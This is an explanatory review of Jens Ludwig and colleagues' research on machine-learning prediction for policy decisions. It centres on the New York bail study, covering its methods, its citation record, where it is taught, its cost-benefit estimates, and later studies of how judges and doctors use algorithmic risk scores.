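# Jens Ludwig's influence on how economists use machine learning for policy prediction

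## What did Ludwig and his co-authors argue, and what did the bail study find?

Jens Ludwig is an economist at the University of Chicago, where he directs the Crime Lab, a research centre that works with public agencies on social problems. He came to machine learning from causal inference, which estimates what an action changes by comparing outcomes with and without it. Since 1995, according to the University of Chicago's *Jens Ludwig* page, he has worked on evaluating Moving to Opportunity, a randomised experiment that offered poor families in public housing the chance to move to less disadvantaged neighbourhoods. Much of the economics of policy in 2015 also relied on causal inference, since choosing a policy seems to require knowing what it would change.

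Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) argued in *Prediction Policy Problems* that many policy decisions depend on a forecast, and that machine learning forecasts better than the regressions economists normally run. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) tested the idea on New York City judges' decisions about which defendants wait for trial in jail. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and the economist Sendhil Mullainathan worked with Ludwig on both papers. Ziad Obermeyer of Harvard Medical School joined them for the first, and the computer scientists Himabindu Lakkaraju and Jure Leskovec joined them for the second. The names are in alphabetical order, so readers can't tell from the bylines who had which idea.

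### Rain dances and umbrellas

The 2015 paper opens with two hypothetical decisions. A policymaker facing a drought is deciding whether to pay for a rain dance, and needs to know whether the dance would cause rain. Another policymaker sees clouds and is deciding whether to take an umbrella to work. This policymaker needs to know only the chance of rain, because carrying an umbrella does not affect the weather. The umbrella decision is a prediction policy problem because the best choice depends on forecasting an outcome that the decision does not change.

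A line of calculus makes the distinction exact. Let X₀ be the action, Y the outcome (rain, say) and π the payoff, which depends on both. The change in payoff from a change in the action is

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y)(∂Y/∂X₀)

The first term, ∂π/∂X₀, is the direct payoff to the action with the outcome held fixed. The payoff to carrying an umbrella depends on whether it rains, so estimating this term requires a forecast of Y. In the second term, ∂Y/∂X₀ is the effect of the action on the outcome, which takes causal inference to estimate, and ∂π/∂Y converts that effect into payoff. An umbrella does not affect the rain, so ∂Y/∂X₀ is zero and only the forecasting term remains. If we ignore the cost of a rain dance, it has no direct payoff, so ∂π/∂X₀ is zero and only the causal term remains. Kleinberg and colleagues do not deny that many real decisions contain both terms, but they argue that economists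 had spent nearly all their effort on the causal one.

In the umbrella case, the decision depends only on the forecast, so the forecasting rule does not need to get the causes of rain right. If the number of commuters carrying umbrellas predicts afternoon rain well, counting them is a good method, even though they do not cause the rain. An economist asking a causal question would exclude that variable.

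### Why an unbiased regression can forecast badly

Ordinary least squares, the standard regression in economics, picks the coefficients that fit the data in hand most closely. Under the usual assumptions those coefficients are unbiased, meaning that over many samples they would average to the true values. This is useful for estimating a coefficient but poorly suited to forecasting. Kleinberg and colleagues give an example with two variables, in which the regression estimates the first coefficient as 1, give or take 0.001, and the second as 4, give or take 10. The unbiased forecast is x₁ + 4x₂, but the 4 is mostly noise, so a sensible forecaster would shrink it towards zero, which biases the coefficient but probably improves the forecasts.

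The general point is that the expected squared error of a forecast splits into two parts, variance and squared bias. Variance is how much the forecast would jump around if the researcher had happened to draw a different sample. Bias is how far the average forecast lies from the truth. Least squares insists on zero bias and accepts whatever variance comes with it. Machine learning, in the sense that matters here, means methods that choose a prediction rule from data by how well it forecasts cases it has not seen, and these methods trade one part against the other. They choose the rule f that minimises

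Σ(yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + λR(f)

The sum measures how far the rule's predictions are from the data. R(f) is a penalty that grows with the complexity of the rule, for example with the size of its coefficients, and λ sets how much weight the penalty gets. When λ = 0, the method is ordinary least squares.

Researchers can use the data to choose λ through cross-validation. They divide the sample into parts, called folds, fit the rule on all but one of them at several values of λ, and check which value gives the best forecasts for the left-out fold. A rule that overfits the quirks of its own sample will forecast that fold poorly. This check lets researchers start with far more variables and interactions than a regression could handle, even more variables than observations. But the rule is tuned to forecast Y, so its coefficients come with no useful guarantee about what drives Y.

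The team used hip and knee replacement as its demonstration. The operation costs about $15,000 and takes months to recover from, so a patient who dies within the year goes through the pain for little of the benefit. From a 20 percent sample of Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, the team took the 98,090 patients who had a replacement in 2010. They fitted a penalised regression with 3,305 variables to two-thirds of them and tested it on the other third. Only 4.2 percent of all the patients died between one and twelve months after surgery, but the deaths were concentrated among those with a high predicted risk. For the riskiest 1 percent, the death rate is 56 percent in the paper's text and 43.5 percent in its table. The table's figure is the better one to use, because a group of that size dying at 43.5 percent would account for about a tenth of all the deaths, which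 is the share given in the text.

The team then simulated giving the operations of the riskiest 10 percent of patients to eligible patients of moderate risk who had not had surgery. Across Medicare, this would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year and redirect $158 million. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived, between three and four for every futile operation avoided, so the risk score, though good, was wrong about most of the people it flagged. The team checked whether the riskiest patients had more to gain from surgery, and found that visits for joint pain, physical therapy and injections did not vary significantly with predicted mortality. Susan Athey, an economist who adapts machine learning to causal questions, later questioned how widely the example applies.

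### The bail data and the missing outcomes

Bail was a better test. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant goes home or waits in jail. By law, the decision depends on what the defendant would do if released, not on guilt or punishment. The causal effect of detention is fairly clear, since a person in jail cannot flee, but the judge does not know whether a particular defendant would flee if released.

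The data covered arrests in New York City from November 2008 to November 2013 and included 758,027 defendants who had faced a release decision. Judges released 73.6 percent of them. New York law required judges to consider only the risk of flight, so the team trained its model to forecast whether a defendant would fail to appear in court, and for convenience called this outcome "crime". The headline results are therefore about missed court dates, not robberies. The model's inputs were age, the current charge, and the criminal record, including earlier missed court dates.

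Kleinberg and colleagues built their model from gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree sorts defendants by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether they have an earlier arrest, and gives everyone in the same final group the same probability. A single small tree predicts poorly, so boosting builds many in sequence, fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their outputs. The team used cross-validation to choose the depth and number of trees. They trained the model on 443,751 cases, tested it on 110,938, and held back 203,338 for a final check.

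Judges released many defendants who were very likely to miss court, based on their records. In the test cases, the algorithm predicted that 62.6 percent of the defendants with the highest 1 percent of risk scores would miss court if released. Judges released 48.5 percent of this group, and 56.3 percent of those released missed court, slightly below the prediction but nearly four times the average.

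Releasing high-risk defendants looks like a mistake, but judges may knowingly tolerate the risk because they think jail is so harmful. The obvious way to check is to compare the people they jailed with the people they released, but nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. This is called the selective labels problem, because outcomes exist only for the people the decision-maker chose to release. If a judge jails a defendant after seeing something alarming in the courtroom, the data can't show whether the judge was right.

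### Strict and lenient judges

Ludwig and his co-authors got around this problem with a method from causal inference, Ludwig's specialty. In New York, which judge hears a case depends mostly on who is working that day. Within a given courthouse, month and day of the week, defendants' recorded traits did not differ systematically between lenient and strict judges. This quasi-random assignment means that two judges with different release rates are in effect deciding about similar groups of defendants.

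If two judges rank defendants by risk and differ only in how much risk they accept, the stricter judge should jail everyone the lenient judge jails, plus the next riskiest defendants. The team sorted the judges into fifths by leniency to test this.

Out of 1,000 typical defendants, the most lenient fifth of judges would release 829. The second-most-lenient fifth would release 6.6 percentage points fewer, so they would jail 66 more people. If they had chosen those 66 by highest risk score, all of them could have come from the riskiest 12.0 percent, a group of 120 people that included 54 the most lenient judges had already jailed. In fact, only 33.2 percent of the extra detentions, about 22 people, came from that group. The other 44 or so had lower scores and were jailed while riskier defendants were released. The even stricter judges showed much the same pattern.

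The extra jailing by this second fifth cut missed court dates by 9.9 percent. Detaining people in order of their risk score would have cut them by 20.1 percent with the same number of people in jail, or by the same 9.9 percent while raising the jailing rate by 2.8 percentage points instead of 6.6. The comparison is persuasive because it requires little guesswork. The additional people to jail are chosen only from those whom lenient judges released, whose behaviour is on record.

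This approach assumes that the lenient judges were no better than other judges at assessing defendants. If they were better, the defendants they released would be unusually safe, and the algorithm's results would partly reflect the judges' skill. The team tested this by training a model only on defendants released by the most lenient judges, then using it to forecast the behaviour of those released by stricter judges. If the lenient judges had been more skilled, the model should have underestimated the risk in the second group, but its forecasts were about right.

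### How large are the gains?

The study's best-known numbers come from a more ambitious exercise, in which the algorithm ranks all the defendants afresh and decides who is jailed and who is released. The published version of *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) reports that crime could fall by up to 24.7 percent with no change in the jailing rate, or jailing could fall by up to 41.9 percent with no increase in crime. The working paper's abstract gave nearly identical figures of 24.8 and 42.0 percent.

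These figures depend on a stronger assumption than the comparison of strict and lenient judges does. The algorithm would release people whom judges had jailed, so the team had to estimate how those people would have behaved. It assumed they would have failed at the same rate as released defendants with the same recorded traits. That works only if the two groups do not differ in unrecorded traits. If judges notice gang tattoos that the files do not mention, and tattooed defendants abscond more often, the simulation is too optimistic.

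Kleinberg and colleagues tested how much defendants' unrecorded traits could shrink the gains. In their worst case, they assumed that every defendant whom the most lenient judges would have jailed would miss court if released. Even then, the simulation kept 58.3 percent of the reduction in crime and 44.2 percent of the reduction in jailing, which comes to about 14 percent less crime or 18 to 19 percent less jailing. This much remains because most of the gains come from jailing high-risk people whom the judges had released, and the outcomes for those people are known.

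The other assumption is that judges always follow the algorithm's recommendations. Ludwig and his co-authors acknowledge that their data could not show how judges would respond, and they call for pilots. Later research has examined how judges use such tools in practice. The 24.7 percent figure is best read as an upper limit on what a risk score could achieve if judges never overrode it badly.

### Other things a judge might care about

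An algorithm's bail decisions can lead to fewer missed court dates than a judge's and still be worse overall, if the judge was also pursuing other goals. The team gave the name "omitted payoff bias" to the error of judging a decision-maker on one predicted outcome when other goals also matter. They chose bail partly because the law limits judges to a few goals. Sentencing would have been a bad choice because a sentence also serves deterrence and retribution, which a forecast of reoffending doesn't measure.

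New York judges may well have had a second goal of preventing violence, although they were not supposed to consider it. Defendants who skip court also tend to get re-arrested, so ranking people by flight risk alone, while jailing the same share of them, would have lowered re-arrests by 11.1 percent and arrests for murder, rape and robbery by 13.3 percent. A model trained directly on those three crimes would have cut arrests for them by 57.3 percent and still led to fewer missed court dates than the judges' decisions did.

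The algorithm did not use race or ethnicity as inputs, though other inputs may correlate with them. Racial and ethnic minorities made up 88.9 percent of the people jailed under the judges' decisions and 90.1 percent under the plain algorithm, with a slightly larger share of Black defendants and a slightly smaller share of Hispanic ones. The plain algorithm therefore left the disparity roughly unchanged. The abstract's claim that crime and disparities can fall together depends on an extra rule. In one version, the algorithm ranks each group separately and stops detaining Black and Hispanic defendants once it reaches the numbers that the judges jailed. This version reduces crime almost as much as the plain algorithm does, and tighter versions bring the minority share below the judges' level while still reducing crime. Reducing both is therefore possible, but only if someone decides to impose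 a rule that takes account of race.

Judges may have goals that nobody measured, such as protecting a defendant's job or family, but the evidence on this is thin. Kleinberg and colleagues went back to a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia that gave eight of sixteen judges guidelines based on statistical forecasts. Those judges moved towards the guidelines. The researchers reason that judges who were already balancing all their goals well would have ignored them. That may be right, but the guidelines' official status might also have led judges to follow them.

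### Why the judges went wrong

To find out where the errors came from, the team trained a second model to estimate how likely a judge was to jail each defendant. This model used the same recorded traits but no information about who later missed court. The team then simulated jailing defendants in order of that likelihood, starting with the highest.

The model that imitated the judges made better decisions than the judges did. With the same 6.6-point increase in jailing that produced a 9.9 percent reduction in missed court dates for the second fifth of judges, the model achieved a 13.4 percent reduction. Overall, its gain was about half that of the risk score. This is surprising if, as economists usually assume, a judge who departs from the pattern knows something that the files leave out, because removing useful knowledge should make decisions worse. Ludwig and his co-authors conclude that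 whatever influenced the judges in those cases, whether a defendant's manner or the judge's own mood, was mostly noise.

To test whether the imitation did better than the judges because it averaged over many of them, the team built separate imitations of individual judges with at least 5,000 cases each. These also did better than the actual judges. Judges were most inconsistent with high-risk defendants, whose predicted chance of jail varied widely even when their risk scores were similar. Judges treated low-risk defendants much more uniformly.

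### Beyond New York, and beyond machine learning

The team repeated the analysis on 151,461 felony defendants arrested between 1990 and 2009 in 40 large urban counties. Most of these counties asked judges to consider public safety as well as flight, so the team counted either a missed court date or a new arrest as "crime". The simulated gains were smaller than in New York, with 18.8 percent less crime at the same release rate or 24.5 percent fewer people jailed at the same crime rate. The data did not identify the judges, so the team could not compare strict judges with lenient ones. The national figures therefore depend entirely on filling in the missing outcomes and are weaker evidence than the New York results.

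Machine learning accounted for only part of the improvement over the judges' decisions. According to the working paper, the boosted trees gave a 25 percent larger gain in crime or jail reduction than logistic regression, a much older standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. The two methods differed most on the highest-risk defendants, agreeing on only 30.6 percent of the cases they placed in the riskiest 1 percent. Among released defendants whom only the trees had flagged, 54.4 percent missed court, against 40 percent of those whom only the regression had flagged. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that the regression also outperformed the judges, and suggest that part of machine learning's value lay in getting economists to look at this kind of problem.

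Ludwig and his co-authors credit the criminologist Richard Berk with pioneering the use of machine learning to forecast crime. The psychologists Robyn Dawes and Paul Meehl had compared expert judgement with statistical rules decades earlier, and in a 1971 study of graduate admissions, Dawes had already tried replacing a decision-maker with a model of that person's decisions. Ludwig and his co-authors call this earlier work visionary but identify what they think it missed. A study of hiring, for instance, could test its rule only on applicants who were hired, and only on one measure of success when the employer cared about several.

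## How often is the work cited, where is it taught and which fields took it up?

CitEc counts citations among the papers in RePEc, an online catalogue of economics research. On 14 March 2026 it listed 257 citations for the bail study and 214 for *Prediction Policy Problems*, making them Ludwig's fourth and fifth most cited works. His most cited work was a paper on Head Start, the US preschool programme for poor children. The table compares these counts with June 2026 counts for Susan Athey's work on machine learning.

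| Paper | Citations in CitEc | Date of count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ludwig: effects of Head Start (2005) | 468 | March 2026 |
| Ludwig: neighbourhood effects on youth crime (2004) | 416 | March 2026 |
| Ludwig: urban poverty and juvenile crime (2001) | 265 | March 2026 |
| Ludwig: *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017) | 257 | March 2026 |
| Ludwig: *Prediction Policy Problems* (2015) | 214 | March 2026 |
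| Athey and Wager: causal forests (2017) | 800 | June 2026 |
| Athey and Imbens: survey of machine learning methods (2019) | 462, plus 439 for the working paper | June 2026 |
| Athey and Wager: policy learning (2020) | 193 | June 2026 |
| Athey: *The Impact of Machine Learning on Economics* (2018) | 158 | June 2026 |

Ludwig's older papers have had longer to collect citations, so annual averages allow a better comparison. The bail study has the highest average of the five papers, at about 29 citations a year since 2017. The Head Start paper has averaged about 22 a year since 2005, and the 2015 paper and the neighbourhood paper have each averaged 19 or 20. Annual averages probably favour the newer papers, because economists now publish more.

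These counts mostly cover economics, because RePEc leaves out most of computer science, law and medicine. That matters for a study with three computer scientists among its five authors. Google Scholar also covers those fields and would show a higher total. Small differences between counts are not meaningful. On 24 April 2026, EconPapers, which also draws on RePEc, listed 213 citations for the 2015 paper by Kleinberg and colleagues, one fewer than CitEc had listed six weeks earlier.

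Counts also depend on how an index handles versions of a paper. CitEc usually combines them, so the bail study's 257 citations cover both the 2017 working paper and the 2018 journal article. Athey's survey with the econometrician Guido Imbens has two entries on her CitEc page, perhaps because the working paper's title lacks the word "That". The survey's total could be from 462 to 901, depending on how many citing works appear under both entries.

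Athey's paper with Stefan Wager on causal forests, a method for estimating how a treatment's effect varies between people, has about three times as many citations as the bail study. The counts were taken three months apart, but that explains almost none of the difference, since the bail study gains only about seven citations in that time. The difference is probably because researchers cite a method whenever they use it, while the bail study is an application, and economists can adopt its way of thinking without citing it every time. Both of Ludwig's papers have citation counts close to that of Athey's paper on policy learning, which is about choosing whom to treat.

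### Courses and reading lists

The economists Raj Chetty and Greg Bruich taught an introductory course at Harvard that required no background in economics or statistics. It had 375 students in spring 2019, according to Opportunity Insights' *Using Big Data to Solve Economic and Social Problems*, and was one of the largest classes at the university. Lecture 13 of 18, "Improving Judicial Decisions", presents the bail study.

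The Harvard materials are free online, and at least one other teacher has reused them. *Improving Judicial Decisions*, a chapter of notes for a fall 2023 course, follows Chetty's notes almost word for word. It opens with experiments on racial discrimination in hiring and on Airbnb, then turns to Israeli parole judges, who granted parole far more often just after a meal break than just before one. It then presents the algorithm from the bail study as a possible remedy for human bias. The chapter explains how the team split its data and why a decision tree with too many branches predicts poorly, and it gives the study's main results for crime and jailing.

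The chapter does not mention the comparison of strict and lenient judges, which is the study's most persuasive evidence. It briefly covers the selective labels problem, but not the assumption about jailed defendants on which the headline figures depend. Students who learn the study this way get its least secure numbers without the main reason to believe that judges make mistakes. The chapter does warn that replacing judges with a model would probably go too far, and discusses whether it is fair to treat people differently because they resemble others who committed crimes.

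*Prediction Policy Problems*, which Ludwig co-wrote, was required reading for a session at the National Bureau of Economic Research's *Young Scholars Workshop on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, held on Zoom on 23 September 2020. Mara Lederman of the University of Toronto led the session, which covered what machine learning means for economic research. The other required readings were Athey's *The Impact of Machine Learning on Economics* and a paper on credit markets.

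Evidence about more recent doctoral and policy-school courses is patchy. *Readings* (AI for Humanity, 2025), the reading list for a University of Copenhagen course, includes the bail study by Kleinberg and colleagues, along with experiments on radiologists and child-protection workers. A set of University of Chicago teaching slides from February 2021 also covers the bail study. The university's Harris School of Public Policy, where Ludwig is a professor, ran six sections of a machine learning course in fall 2025, according to the syllabus, *Machine Learning for Public Policy-Python* (Clapp and Levy, 2025). That shows demand for the subject among policy students, but a course on the methods doesn't necessarily assign Ludwig's papers.

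The ideas can spread without the papers, as a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) shows. *Microeconomic Theory and Public Policy* (MIT OpenCourseWare, 2025) is mostly about economic theory and causal inference, but one of its last sessions is on prediction and decision-making. The slides for that session are titled *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions*, which reverses the two halves of the bail study's title. The reading list assigns neither of Ludwig's two papers for the session. Students instead read two health-care papers, both with Mullainathan and Obermeyer among their authors.

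Mullainathan has also taught the subject in person. In spring 2024, he and the economist Ashesh Rambachan taught a new MIT course on algorithms and behavioural science to advanced students from several disciplines (MIT, *A data-driven approach to making better choices*, 2024). So some of the teaching comes from the original team and its collaborators. We can't tell from a handful of courses with public materials what a typical economics student reads.

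### From courtrooms to workplaces, hospitals and colleges

A later paper by Ludwig shows the spread across fields better. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) calculated the social return on algorithms in criminal justice, workplace regulation, medicine and education. Members of the 2015 team wrote the studies used for criminal justice and medicine, and researchers outside that team wrote those on regulation and education.

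The measure is the marginal value of public funds (MVPF), which divides a policy's benefit to people by its net cost to the government:

MVPF = ΔW / (ΔE − ΔC)

ΔW is what the affected people would be willing to pay for the policy's effects. ΔE is the government's upfront spending, such as the cost of building an algorithm, and ΔC is the money the policy later saves the government. An MVPF of 2 means that each dollar of net public spending produces two dollars of benefit.

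For New York bail cases, the calculation starts from the bail study's simulation, in which the algorithm could cut detentions by up to 40 percent with no increase in crime or missed court dates. Because judges would not always follow the algorithm, the authors assume only a quarter of that gain, or 10 percent fewer detentions. They also assume that judges would otherwise detain half of the defendants in 20,000 cases a year, so the tool would prevent 1,000 detentions annually.

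They value freedom at $2,200 and higher earnings at $1,000 for each defendant who avoids jail, for a total of $3.2 million a year. They don't quantify any value the wider public places on the tool (ΔWP), but argue that it should not be negative because crime does not rise.

The savings to the government are much larger. An average stay in the Rikers Island jail lasts 115 days and costs about $1,500 a day. Most of that money goes on staff and buildings that the city pays for whether or not one more person is in jail, so the authors count only 20 percent of it as savings. That gives $34,500 per detention, or $34.5 million a year. News reports put the cost of building and deploying the tool at $2.7 million. The authors raise this to $4 million and assume that the city has to rebuild the tool every year, although New York was still using the 2019 version in early 2024. In millions of dollars,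 the result is

MVPF = (ΔWP + 3.2) / (4 − 34.5) = infinity

The denominator is negative because the tool saves the government more than it costs. Ordinary division would give a negative number, but economists by convention call the MVPF infinite when a policy benefits people and pays for itself. A policy that saved the government one dollar and one that saved it a billion could both have an infinite MVPF, so the term does not mean that the benefits are unlimited. Ludwig and colleagues acknowledge that other measures would give large but finite values. By their numbers, leaving out ΔWP, the tool's benefits and savings come to about nine times its cost.

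The result depends heavily on the jail savings. The paper notes that staffing at Rikers has hardly changed while the number of people held there has fallen sharply. If spending did not fall at all, the net cost would be $4 million and the MVPF would be only 0.8, again leaving out ΔWP. But the savings could be far smaller than assumed and still cover the tool's cost. With 1,000 fewer detentions, each avoided detention would need to save $4,000, a little over 2 percent of the average cost of a stay.

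The other three cases also come out as infinite, though the evidence behind them varies:

- **Workplace safety.** The US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, chooses sites to inspect by their recent injury counts. Choosing them by predicted injuries instead would prevent at least 15,934 serious injuries, worth $844 million to workers and $209.3 million in extra tax revenue. Choosing them by the estimated effect of an inspection would prevent 16,524, only slightly more.
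- **Heart-attack tests.** Better selection of patients for testing, together with a stricter standard for when a test is worthwhile, would save Medicare about $4.8 billion a year. Some of this saving comes from the stricter standard, not from better forecasts.
- **College placement.** An algorithm assigned students to remedial or college-level courses. It saved the average student $150 and cost $140 per student to run, while government subsidies fell by $230.

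The college case is the only one of the four with estimates from a randomised trial. The other three rely on simulations of what would happen if officials or doctors used the forecasts. The college case also has the narrowest margin, with a net public saving of $90 per student.

Ludwig and his co-authors give two reasons why the returns are so high. Economists usually assume that a government already serves the people who would benefit most, so expanding a programme brings smaller and smaller gains. But if officials rank cases badly, they miss some of the most valuable ones, and a better ranking can reach those without a larger programme. The second reason is that software costs little to run again, while a social programme that works with a skilled and devoted staff often gets worse as it grows.

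Ludwig and colleagues call for more research on these algorithms, including pilots and careful evaluation, rather than wide adoption by governments. They say it would be premature to claim that algorithms beat other policies on average, because they picked their four examples and did not survey the field. In the library of MVPF estimates they used for comparison, 19 of 130 policies already had infinite values.

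Their caution about small places follows from the New York numbers. At $34,500 saved per detention, a $4 million tool has to prevent about 116 detentions to pay for itself. New York could plausibly prevent that many every year, but a small suburb probably could not unless it shared the tool with other places. A tool may also become less accurate as conditions change, and nobody knows in advance how the people using it will respond.

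The 2024 paper shows that the prediction approach has applications in several fields, but the paper itself has had little visible influence so far. CitEc listed only two citations for it in March 2026.

### Credit for joint work

CitEc does not divide citations between co-authors, so Ludwig's page shows all 257 for the bail study, which he wrote with Kleinberg and three others. An equal split would give each author about 51, but there is no reason to think that the five contributed equally.

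Ludwig's own part is a little clearer in the case of the New York tool. The Mayor's Office of Criminal Justice asked his research centre, the Crime Lab, to help update the city's risk score, so the centre helped turn the idea into something judges could use. On recent data, the old score recommended release for 31.7 percent of Black defendants and 41.1 percent of white defendants, while the new one recommended it for 83.9 and 83.5 percent. But Greg Stoddard led the Crime Lab's project team, and ideas42, a non-profit that Mullainathan co-founded, helped design the tool's interface.

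A citation also shows little about how the citing author used the paper. Some economists build a forecasting model and compare it with human decisions, while others mention the bail study once in an introduction or cite it to disagree. Recent works citing Ludwig include papers on tennis umpires, child protection and job recommendations, but also one on herders in north-western China. CitEc pools citations to all of Ludwig's papers, so its list does not show which of these works cite the research on prediction.

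## What have later studies of judges, doctors and caseworkers found?

The bail study found that an algorithm ranked defendants by risk better than New York's judges did, but its headline numbers hold only if judges follow the ranking. It did not show whether people decide better when they see a risk score and are free to ignore it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research on courts and treated prediction and its effect on decisions separately. In their reading, comparisons of algorithms with judges give mixed results, and showing judges a score has had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. Two recent trials in child protection are more encouraging.

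### Mistakes in bail hearings and emergency rooms

In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (2024), Ashesh Rambachan reexamined New York's bail decisions and tested whether unrecorded information or other goals could explain each judge's choices. Assuming certain limits on what judges care about, these factors could not explain the choices of at least 20 percent of the judges. The share who predict badly may be higher, because a judge who does so can still pass the test.

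Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer, both from the 2015 team, asked a similar question about doctors in *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2022). They built a model of each emergency patient's risk of a heart attack and compared it with doctors' decisions about whom to test. Doctors tested many low-risk patients who did not benefit, and failed to test many high-risk patients who later became seriously ill or died. Paying doctors for each test might explain the excess testing, but it can't easily explain both errors. The pair confirmed the pattern by comparing hospital shifts that tested more patients with shifts that tested fewer, much as the bail study compared strict and lenient judges.

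Decisions also depend on who makes them. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied more than 22,000 bail cases decided by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. In similar cases, the same magistrate ruled the same way 76 percent of the time, while different magistrates agreed about 55 percent of the time. The study did not look at what defendants did after release, so it measures consistency, not accuracy.

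A study by Manchanda and colleagues complicates the bail study's conclusion that a judge's departures from the usual pattern are mostly noise. They read the records for a sample of rulings that no simple model of the magistrate could reproduce. Every one involved an error in the data, charges in another county, or details that the magistrate had mentioned but the data lacked. So the magistrates often had reasons for these rulings, though those reasons may still be poor guides to risk.

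### What judges add when they override a score

The fullest study of such reasons is *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023). It covers 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided between 2016 and 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges saw a recommendation to release or detain and two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. They overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of those to detain.

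An override can mean two different things. The judge may simply be stricter or more lenient than the people who set the algorithm's threshold, or may disagree about which defendants are risky. To isolate the disagreement, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate:

ΔMⱼ = Mⱼ − Aⱼ

Mⱼ is the share of defendants released by judge j who missed court or were arrested again. Aⱼ is the share who would have done so if the algorithm had released the same number of people, starting with those with the lowest scores. The difference between the two, ΔMⱼ, is zero for a judge who differs from the algorithm only in strictness. A positive value means the judge's overrides made decisions less accurate.

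Selective labels make Aⱼ hard to measure, since the algorithm would release some people whom judges jailed and whose outcomes if released were never observed. The team took all the defendants at or below a given risk score and plotted each judge's release rate for that group against the misconduct rate among those released. They then fitted a line through these points and extended it to a release rate of 100 percent, where no outcomes would be missing. Because judges were assigned almost at random, the value at that point estimates the risk of the whole group, whichever judge heard the cases. The estimate was 13.8 percent for defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing and 14.7 percent for all defendants. They repeated this at different scores to get a value of Aⱼ for every judge.

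This method doesn't require judges to be equally good at assessing defendants, but its result depends heavily on the line. Without the line, assuming the best or the worst about everyone in jail gives a range of 0 to 98 percent for the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm. A more cautious version extended the line only to the most lenient judge's release rate and allowed for the full range of outcomes beyond that. It still put the share at 87 percent or more.

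Angelova and colleagues' main estimate was that 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. The researchers also estimated that 69 percent of judges did worse than they would have by releasing people at random. That estimate is much less certain, with a standard error of 14.1 points, so the true share could plausibly be below half.

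The misconduct rate among defendants whom judges released was 15.9 percent, higher than the 14.7 percent expected if they had released everyone. That reflects badly on the judges' choices, but releasing everyone would still lead to more misconduct overall. Judges released 83 percent of defendants, so about 13 in every 100 defendants were released and then missed court or were arrested again, compared with nearly 15 if everyone were released.

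The remaining 10 percent of judges were both more accurate and fairer than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues and in similar cases, so the difference seems to come from how they used information the algorithm lacked. The team checked this by training a model to imitate the judges' decisions, as the bail study had done. The weaker judges did worse than this model, like the judges in New York, but the better ones outperformed it.

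Weaker judges gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses. They also became harsher on low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence. In a survey, they put more weight on demographic factors such as race, while the better judges paid more attention to mental health, drug use and money.

It would be hard to let only the better judges override the score, because most estimates for individual judges are too noisy to identify the better ones reliably, though a judge's performance in earlier cases did help predict performance in later ones. Years of experience, political party and a law degree did not help identify the better judges, but former police officers were less likely to be among them.

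All 62 judges could see the scores, so the study compares judges using the tool with the tool alone. It doesn't measure how the same judges would have done without the tool.

### Giving scores to judges and lawyers

In the early 2000s, Virginia's courts began using risk scores when sentencing people convicted of nonviolent felonies, to keep many low-risk offenders out of jail and prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges changed their sentencing in response, but found no detectable gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration.

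The 2019 version by Stevenson and Doleac shows how both could be true. Offenders who scored just low enough for a recommendation of leniency were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those who narrowly missed it, but fewer than half of the people recommended for an alternative to jail or prison received one. The overall incarceration rate did not change relative to that of offenders whom the policy did not cover. People with low scores served less time and people with high scores served more, without a clear reduction in reoffending. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time.

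In *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2024), Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed a randomised trial in which the judge saw a risk assessment in some bail cases but not others. Seeing it did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate, and the tool's recommendations alone generally did worse than the judge's decisions. The second result conflicts with the mid-Atlantic study, so whether an algorithm predicts better than a judge seems to depend on the tool and the court.

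A recommendation can also change a judge's decisions without adding new information about risk. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Recommending leniency raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in borderline cases. This may be partly because official advice gives judges some protection if someone they release commits a crime.

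Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders fits this idea. The state designed it only to allow longer sentences for high-risk offenders, yet sentences became shorter on average. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have given judges political cover to be lenient, though they can't rule out other explanations.

In *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms*, Abrams, Collopy and colleagues (2026) gave public defenders software that predicted their clients' sentences. The defenders had said they were interested, but so few used it that the researchers could not measure any effect on sentencing. In interviews, lawyers were reluctant to change how they worked and doubted that the tool would help. Some distrusted it because it lacked information they had, even though its predictions were more accurate than theirs.

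### Radiologists with AI predictions

Doctors have similar trouble combining a prediction with their own judgement. In an experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues varied whether professional radiologists saw an AI prediction and whether they saw background information about the patient. According to Angelova and colleagues, the predictions did not make a correct decision more likely on average unless the radiologists also saw the background information.

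Agarwal and colleagues traced the problem to how radiologists revised their opinions. The radiologists gave the prediction too little weight compared with their own view. They also treated the two as independent evidence, although both drew on the same image, so they became too confident when the two agreed.

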